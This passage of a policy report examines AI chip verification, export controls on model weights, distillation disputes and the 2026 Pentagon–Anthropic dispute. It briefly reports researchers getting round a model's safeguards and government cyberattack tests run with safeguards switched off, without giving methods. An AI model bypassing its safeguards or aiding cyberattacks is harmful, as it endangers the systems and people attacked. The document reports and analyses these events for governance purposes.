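Location checks could help detect smuggled chips. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to travel there and back. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. A chip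 diverted from Europe to China would answer tens of milliseconds late, not a few microseconds as Belfield says, so the check is easier than he suggests.

The check has two weaknesses. It locates the chip's secret code rather than the chip, so a thief who extracted the code could use it to answer from Singapore while the chip worked elsewhere. A chip that stops answering may also just be broken or switched off, so someone would have to go and look.

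### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips by how close they were to use. Some examples:

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Visits to data centres; monitoring of electricity use; cloud companies' billing records |
| Needs engineering work | Chip registries; location checks by software; identity checks on cloud customers |
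| Needs research | Meters inside chips that count calculations; proof of how a developer trained a model; remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large training run only after several governments approve it |

Checking chips' locations with software would be fairly cheap. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. But a treaty would also depend on meters and proofs of training, which are among the least developed mechanisms. Ansari quotes an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. By then China may be making many more of its own chips, in which case the United States and its allies could no longer insist on the features.

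Ansari argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does with an IAEA seal. This is a sensible standard for chips already in use. A government laboratory could open and alter a few of them, but altering thousands would be very expensive. The standard offers less protection against a government that secretly changes the design at the factory, because every chip in the production run would then have the same flaw.

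### Chips and uranium compared

The comparison of producers comes from Belfield.

| Property | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls | One to three companies for many steps of production |
| Counting | Inspectors must weigh and sample gas, liquid and powder | Inspectors can count chips and read their identities |
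| Size and traces | A few kilograms matter, but radiation and dust can reveal them | A chip is easy to hide and emits no radiation; a large data centre uses a lot of power and gives off heat |
| Ageing | Plutonium-239 takes 24,000 years to lose half its atoms | Newer chips overtake it within a few years |
| Civil demand | Mainly power stations and research | Businesses of almost every kind |
| Dangerous quantity | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | No agreed figure |

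AI chips are easy to count and their production is concentrated, which would help inspectors. But Belfield's figures describe an industry that the United States and its allies control, and he expected China to need years or even decades to build its own. Huawei's progress now makes that forecast look too confident. A registry would include Huawei's chips only if China agreed.

Chips age quickly, so a country that loses access to new ones soon falls behind its rivals, which gives countries some reason to comply with the agreement. But old chips still work, and better training methods let them produce more capable models each year. A stock of chips that seemed harmless when inspectors first counted it could therefore become dangerous even if no one moves it.

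The hardest problem is that AI chips also have civilian uses. Power-station fuel usually needs months of further enrichment before it can go into a bomb, but a bank could switch its chips to training a dangerous model in an afternoon without moving them, and an inspector who counted them would find none missing. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work.

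### If one per cent of a million chips went missing

Suppose a country starts the year with 900,000 H100s, buys 150,000 and retires 50,000. Inspectors then count 990,000. The nuclear formula gives:

(900,000 + 150,000 − 50,000) − 990,000 = 10,000 chips unaccounted for

A 1 per cent discrepancy at a plutonium plant might be measurement error, but in an inventory of one million chips it means that 10,000 chips are missing or the records are wrong.

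An owner who wanted to hide the loss could claim to have scrapped 60,000 chips instead of 50,000. Inspectors would have to see the broken chips before accepting the claim. The owner could also fill the empty places with dummies, so that a simple count still came to a million. Inspectors would then have to test individual chips, and the IAEA has a formula for how many:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of chips that should be there, D is the number of dummies, and β is the chance inspectors are willing to accept of missing the fraud. With a million chips, 10,000 dummies and a β of 5 per cent, inspectors would need to test only 300 chips (n) at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy.

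Smaller losses are much harder to detect. Inspectors would have to test about 3,900 chips to detect 758 missing H100s, roughly the limit in the American remote access rule of November 2026, and about 312,000 to detect eight missing H100s. These figures also assume that the inspectors recognise every dummy and that the owner cannot borrow real chips from another data centre during the visit.

Inspectors would have little time to detect missing chips. 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed could perform 10²⁵ calculations in about a month. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses a systemic risk. In about two months, the chips could match the 2 × 10²⁵ calculations that, by Belfield's figure, OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A yearly count would come too late to stop either training run. But leading developers now use hundreds of thousands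 of chips, so 10,000 would be far too few to match their latest models. Whether the loss was an emergency would depend on which models people considered dangerous.

### A threshold that keeps moving

Critics object that there is no agreed figure for how many chips are dangerous. Supporters can reply that the significant quantity used in nuclear inspections is also a convention, since the American figure for plutonium, 4 kilograms, is half the International Atomic Energy Agency's. But those two figures differ only by a factor of two and are both based on the physics of a bomb, while estimates for chips could differ by a factor of thousands, depending on whether the concern is a model like GPT-4 or one that could outthink its makers.

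Any figure would also go out of date as developers learned to get the same ability from less computing. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to have the power to halt training runs above a set limit. They suggest that experts regularly review the limit and lower it when a model reaches a known level of performance with less computing than before. This would keep the rule current, but inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips, and the sampling formula shows that this becomes increasingly expensive.

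Developers can also divide training between sites. According to Ansari, companies have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (weights) on computers spread across several continents, though it is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the best ones. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if such methods succeeded or if more computing stopped producing better models.

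Scher (2026) concludes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt would have to restrict research as well as chips. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his colleagues have drafted a treaty to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He cites a study of the improvements in training methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had made about half of the improvements with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

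His 28 proposals therefore include many ways of watching people. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the American securities regulator does by giving them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. Inspectors could work permanently inside AI companies, as nuclear regulators have done at every American nuclear power station since 1978. AI programs could search the companies' code for forbidden work and report only violations, so inspectors would not have to read trade secrets.

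Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough that monitoring them is conceivable. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers working in secret would eventually need more chips, which would make them easier to detect. But AI systems may soon do most of this research, and they are much easier to copy and hide than experts. The proposals would also give inspectors far more access to private work than the Additional Protocol does, and several governments would have to trust one another with that access.

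### Distrust of inspectors

Rival governments have good reason to be wary of inspections. Inspectors sent to check on an AI company could steal its methods or models, much as inspectors under the Baruch Plan of 1946 would have found targets for American bombers. Companies may object too. Belfield writes that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets.

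He would limit visits to the largest data centres and have inspectors check randomly chosen racks for tampering, without looking at the work on them. Governments could also use satellites to detect the heat from a large undeclared data centre. The early American-Soviet arms agreements relied on satellites and other intelligence because the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors. Neither the visits nor the satellites would reveal a small laboratory or what a known data centre was computing.

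Remote off-switches would cause even more suspicion. Whoever controlled them could stop a country's AI industry, whereas the IAEA cannot shut down a country's reactors remotely. Some designers propose requiring a majority of governments to agree before anyone could use the switches, but Ansari found no detailed design for such a system.

Belfield expected that distrust would probably keep China out of the agency, at least at first. Without China, the agreement would resemble CoCom more than the IAEA, because a group of allies would be restricting sales to a rival they could not inspect. It could still improve safety among the members and make smuggling harder, but it would not provide evidence that Chinese companies were under similar limits, which the American government would most need before limiting its own companies.

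### Support from governments

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and other leaders supported the idea of an IAEA for AI. The next year ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. Belfield hoped the network would grow into such an agency, although its purpose was to test models jointly rather than to count chips.

In April 2026 Ansari described the international proposals as still conceptual or in early negotiation. Domestic rules have not filled the gap. The European Union relies on developers to report how much computing they use and has no independent technical means to check their reports. A 2023 American order required similar reports, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The American export rules of November 2026 collect some of the information a registry would need, but they do not let foreign inspectors into American data centres.

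## Controls on AI models, 2025–2026

Limits on chips make it harder for a country to train and run AI models, but they do not stop a finished model's abilities from reaching other countries. A thief can copy the weights, or the developer can share or publish them. A foreign customer can use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A rival can train its own model on the outputs of another, a method called distillation. Researchers who know how to build models can also take jobs abroad.

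The American government has tried to use export law against the first two. It has mostly responded to distillation with warnings and threats of sanctions, and it can apply the existing rule on deemed exports to people.

### A control on weights that nobody enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set limits on chips and also put model weights on the control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that officials chose the weights because producing them takes thousands of advanced chips and several months, whereas a model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to work out. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards more easily, and a single leak could be permanent because the thief could send copies anywhere.

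The rule required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose weights the developer has not published) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which is about a month of computing on 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their top speed. Officials would normally approve exports to 18 allies and refuse them elsewhere. American and allied companies could keep weights at their own sites in most other countries if they met security standards. The rule also covered foreign models trained on chips that American export law controlled.

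The bureau left several things free:

- weights that a developer had published;
- closed models less capable than the best published one;
- the use of any model through a website or a programming interface, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model;
- access to weights by foreign employees of American and allied companies.

The second exemption was clever because it would have raised the limit automatically whenever someone published a better model. In the 1990s, presidents had to raise the computer limits themselves and usually did so late.

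Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). It formally repealed the rule only in November 2026, so for 18 months the United States had a weights control that it did not enforce. Nobody can say how well the rule would have worked. A licence requirement would not have deterred a thief, although the security standards for weights stored abroad might have made theft harder.

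### The order to cut off Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the best human experts.

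Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to get round some of Fable's safeguards, and senior officials heard about it. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The company now needed a licence to provide either model to any other country, or to a foreign national anywhere, including its own staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

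Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

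Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It later reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the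 government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which is hard to explain if the technique itself was the danger.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It allowed a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence, but did not mention Fable. On the same day another AI developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, as the law firm Mayer Brown reported on Mondaq (2026).

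The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give officials earlier access to new models for testing, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

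The order got the government what it wanted in 18 days. It was a strange export control because it cut off Americans along with everyone else, and the eventual remedy was a better filter that did not depend on nationality.

### Whether access is an export

The letter gave two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Neither the rule nor the letter explained why Canadians or Britons should need a licence.

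Lawyers also doubted that a person who uses a model over the internet receives an export. A deemed export occurs only when a company "releases" technology or source code to a foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights, design or code. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security had explained that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the bill that would give the bureau power over remote access, but it had not become law by November, according to WilmerHale.

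The government could reply that giving access to a model amounts to releasing the technology, because a rival can use the model's answers to reproduce its abilities. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters this with a comparison to ordinary software. The law does not treat showing a foreigner the version of a program that a computer runs as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. This is a strong argument about the existing rules but a weaker one about what the rules should be, since collecting a model's answers is easier to automate than taking a program apart.

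*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests a narrower legal basis for the controls. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include an answer that helped someone build a controlled cyber weapon. But that would justify blocking only such answers, and most of Fable's customers weren't asking for them. One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted its controls a week later.

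The government might still have won. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that courts give the government considerable leeway on national security, and that lawyers had been too quick to predict defeat for an earlier measure against Anthropic. The bureau's November 2026 rule on rented computing power depends on a similarly broad view of its authority.

### Foreign researchers

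Export law applies with more certainty to employees who handle the weights themselves. Rozenshtein regards the weights as the clearest example of controlled technology, and giving them to a foreign colleague would probably be a release. But he warns that enforcing this could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government. Over time, it would make it hard for American companies to recruit the foreign talent they depend on.

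American officials have twice accepted this argument. The 2025 rule exempted foreign employees of American and allied companies, and Lutnick's second letter exempted Anthropic's after two weeks. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, had the FBI investigate people before they could see restricted information. The government has no such system for AI, so it largely relies on AI companies to decide whom to trust with their weights.

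The deemed-export rule is also a poor way to stop skills from spreading, because it does little to restrict people who take no documents when they leave but still have the good judgement they developed.

### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, developers put questions to a strong "teacher" model and use its answers to train a "student". In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve an Alibaba model. The student cannot acquire all the teacher's abilities this way, and its developer still needs chips. But one expensive answer can be used many times, according to a Reuters investigation that NDTV published.

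AI companies everywhere use distillation, often on their own models, and the technique is not illegal. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs without permission. Private lawsuits do little to deter companies that break these terms from another country, so American officials have looked for stronger penalties. In July 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft".

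In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of making millions of requests to American models since late 2024. The agencies said that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about the requests. They urged American companies to watch for suspicious use and share what they found.

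American officials had already raised such complaints with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

The agencies' evidence that distillation took place is more persuasive than their claim about its importance. They say DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 using GPT-5, among other models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it can only have helped later versions. They also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. But Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026. Fable 5's answers could have improved the final stages of training but can hardly explain all of K3's abilities.

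Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. He expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it. He thinks a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, since any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and he proposes punishing companies for fraud instead. This is more practical because investigators can prove that someone used false accounts more easily than they can prove where a model learned something.

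### Open-weight models and how far behind they are

Anyone, including a foreign user, can download an open-weight model without a licence or account. The bureau exempted such models from its 2025 rule because it judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being, partly since the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones.

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart measured part of that gap in July 2026, when they tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Woodward and Rogoyski give the results:

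| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control through a flaw in a widely used piece of browser software, 41 tasks | 0 | About 20 |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Completed attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An open model that succeeds once in ten attempts is also more worrying than that rate suggests, because its user can try again.

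Woodward and Rogoyski judge that the gap in these skills is real but narrowing. Such results are hard to convert into a lag in months. The nearest overall estimate comes from Tom's Hardware, which in September 2026 put Chinese models in general, many of them open-weight, three to six months behind. If open models lag by about that much, the 2025 rule would have controlled a new leading model's weights for only three to six months before an open model caught up and the exemption applied.

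A delay of a few months can still be useful because it gives companies time to use a new model to find flaws and repair them before attackers have an equally good one. But the delay is much shorter than CoCom's supporters hoped for, and it depends partly on what Chinese companies decide to publish.

### China's draft controls

China may soon restrict some of those decisions. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require licences for the rest. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) reports that companies had to begin registering planned exports immediately, although the draft was open for public comment until 15 November.

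The draft would let foreign customers keep using Chinese models through websites and cloud services, but would require permission to send a model's weights or source code abroad if the model was large or advanced enough. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the criteria include having at least 2 trillion parameters or ranking among the world's top ten. CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026), a Russian report, adds a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, the figure in the American rule of 2025. Open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

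China is therefore proposing a policy close to the one the United States wrote and abandoned. Its commerce ministry says it wants to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) offers another explanation, that China has used this list to gain leverage from technologies where it leads, such as rare-earth processing. Both motives are plausible. The exemption for open models suggests that China also does not want to lose the foreign users those models have attracted.

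The draft could cause the most trouble for Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Installing a covered model in a foreign data centre would count as an export, though a company that owned the data centre might get automatic approval. A Chinese developer that rented enough chips in Malaysia could need a Chinese licence for its model, and the data centre could need an American licence for the chips.

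### How well the precedents fit

The strictest precedent is Restricted Data, the American category of nuclear information that is secret from the moment it is created. A similar rule for AI would let the government control a model's weights as soon as a company had trained them, instead of sending a letter after the model's release. But nuclear secrets were of little use to a country without uranium plants, which took years to build. Someone who steals weights needs only enough chips to run the model, far fewer than are needed to train it. In this respect, stealing weights is more like stealing a finished bomb than stealing its blueprints, except that the owner still has the original and the thief can make copies.

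The government's experience with Restricted Data may be more relevant than the law itself. The Atomic Energy Commission usually secured the cooperation of private companies and publishers by asking for it, and avoided testing its powers in court. Anthropic also complied at once with an order it thought wrong. Such compliance depends on the companies being few and having much to lose, and the government has no similar influence over Moonshot.

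The Bucy Report's view that know-how matters more than products fits AI only in part. The report held that a buyer learned little from a product without help from the seller's engineers. This still seems right in one respect, since a model's weights do not explain how to train a better model. But the weights give their holder the model's full ability, and the holder can adapt the model to new work.

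Distillation is harder to reconcile with the report. According to the report, a customer would need years of questions and answers with the supplier's experts to learn a technology. A model lets any customer ask thousands of questions a day without its maker taking part. Online access can therefore be both a product sale and a teaching programme, and an export officer cannot approve one while refusing the other.

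Encryption is the best precedent for open weights, because people can copy and publish both at almost no cost. The encryption controls had some effect while most people relied on American software, and the June order worked for a similar reason, as the models were available only from Anthropic and the cloud companies that carried them. But a published encryption program remains useful for years, whereas a model falls behind within months and needs expensive chips to serve many users. Controls on models can therefore gain time that controls on encryption programs could not, if the developer keeps the weights secret.

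The order also gave foreign customers a reason to look for alternatives, as the conditions on India's Cray supercomputer had done. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. They recognise that few countries could afford to train a leading model themselves.

### What fits in a file

Some of what a company needs to build a leading model can be copied in minutes, while the rest depends on experienced staff and the machines they use.

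| Part | Does it fit in a file? | How a rival could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Theft, sharing or publication |
| Model design and training code | Yes | Published research, theft or working it out |
| Training examples | Yes | Collecting them, or distillation |
| Judging which small experiments will succeed at full size | Only partly | Hiring researchers or repeating the experiments |
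| Keeping a very large group of chips working on one training run | Only partly | Practice on a large cluster |
| Finding and fixing weaknesses in safeguards | Only partly | Experience with many users and attackers |

The Bucy Report's advice applies best to the lower half of the table, where current controls do least. Chip controls limit how much practice a rival's engineers can get on large clusters, but Chinese companies already have capable researchers, and governments have been reluctant to restrict who may work for an AI company.

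As AI models get better at choosing experiments and diagnosing failed training runs, their weights will contain more of the skill that used to exist only in research teams. A thief who copied such a model would also get some of the know-how for building its successor.

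## AI companies compared with defence contractors, 2023–2026

American officials cannot protect AI weights or training methods without help from the companies that own them. The Atomic Energy Commission was in a stronger position because it owned the plants its contractors ran. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to change the terms under which Anthropic supplied its model Claude. The resulting dispute tested how far a government can pressure a company that earns most of its money from other customers.

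### Money, ownership and risk

| | Atomic contractors, 1942–1957 | Large defence contractors today | Leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main facilities | Government owned them | Mostly company-owned | Company-owned or rented from cloud providers |
| Funding | Government repaid costs, often with a fixed fee | Government contracts and shareholders | Investors and commercial customers |
| Sales to the state | All of the atomic work | Most sales | A small share |
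| Clearances | Everyone with access to restricted information | Staff on classified work | Staff on classified work |
| Foreign staff | Almost none after 1946 | Limited by clearances and export law | Common in research |
| Liability | Government carried the main risks | Mostly the company | The company |
| Refusing work | Possible, as DuPont showed in 1946 | Possible, but there are few other buyers | Possible, but Anthropic paid a penalty |

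In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI a year later at $100 billion. If Anthropic earned only a quarter of that, the agreement, averaging at most $100 million a year, provided no more than 0.4 per cent of its revenue, whereas Lockheed Martin made about 73 per cent of its 2024 sales to the American government.

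AI companies do not need the state's capital either. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. That is 14 times the $5.8 billion that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports the Pentagon earmarked for nine notable AI firms in its last fiscal year. The $5.8 billion was about 0.6 per cent of the Pentagon's budget, although the ceilings on the firms' contracts are much higher.

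Lauren Dailey, a former Pentagon buyer, said in 2021 that in Silicon Valley the department was "not even an important minority buyer". She helped to popularise "other transaction" agreements, of which the Pentagon signed about 1,700 in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024. These agreements are exempt from most contracting rules and leave all terms open to negotiation, including those on intellectual property. DuPont, by contrast, handed over all its patents from the Manhattan Project. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) calls the Pentagon's current strategy for acquiring rights in AI systems "conflicted". The department published a guide to the subject in August 2025 and was in a dispute with Anthropic within five months.

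The clearance system has carried over to AI companies more easily. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The clearance did not bring the company's commercial research under government security, and foreign researchers still work there. The June 2026 directive briefly cut them off from the company's newest models.

AI companies also face their own legal risks. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had used as training data. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices in November 2026.

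### Two limits on the use of Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version called Claude Gov. The contract allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

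In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

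The Pentagon became more suspicious after an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's role in an American operation that month. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports filed by Anthropic identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation, but officials still doubted whether they could rely on Claude during a war.

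On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened otherwise to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

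Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It rested on two laws and kept Anthropic out of certain Pentagon contracts and subcontracts, a narrower legal effect than he had announced. The next day, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Michael had also written the memorandum, in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

### Two courts, two answers

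Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington, because Congress had assigned challenges under the two laws to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures later that month and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing.

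Lin's strongest evidence contradicted Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. It showed that the company could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued that a future version might be "poisoned", but the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it. Lin also thought it inconsistent for the government to threaten to treat the company as essential to national security and, days later, to label it a danger.

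The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one on 25 September. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers "any person" who might manipulate a product to affect how it works. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this openly when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that its intentions were noble, but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

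Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the Act did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

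Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could apply the same label to almost any supplier, because most commercial AI models refuse some requests. The concern behind that reading is still reasonable. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical technology should not keep control over lawful military uses. A commander who learns mid-operation that a model will not do a task has a serious problem, whatever the supplier's motives. But the Pentagon could have avoided that problem by testing the model or buying another one, and Anthropic had offered to help it change suppliers.

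On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that reaches every contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 5 December.

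The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work for it, but other agencies may use Anthropic's products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a hurried transfer to other companies' models, after the military had used Claude in the Iran war even though the talks had failed. Michael said on television in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). That does not match the court record, in which the company had given up everything except the two limits.

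OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It says its contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right, because the companies and the Pentagon have published little about these contracts. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon agreed to limits much like those it had blacklisted Anthropic over.

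### What the Defense Production Act would allow

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Its first title mainly lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and require private companies to fill defence orders before any others.

The Defense Production Act's power to put defence orders first fits AI fairly well. If computing power were short, the Pentagon could require a company to serve its requests ahead of commercial customers'. President Biden had already used the Act to make AI developers report on large training runs. According to Lawfare, that precedent makes it harder to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, but it does not make every demand lawful.

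Hegseth wanted more than a place at the front of the queue. A commentary for the Institute for Law & AI stresses that the answer depends on exactly what the government demands:

- Supplying the existing model without the two contractual limits may be within the Act. The government would be changing the terms of sale for a product that Anthropic already makes.
- Retraining Claude to remove its refusals looks more like ordering a new product. AllMind AI, summarising the legal analysis, adds that this could violate the First Amendment, and that courts might want clearer authority from Congress for so large a power.

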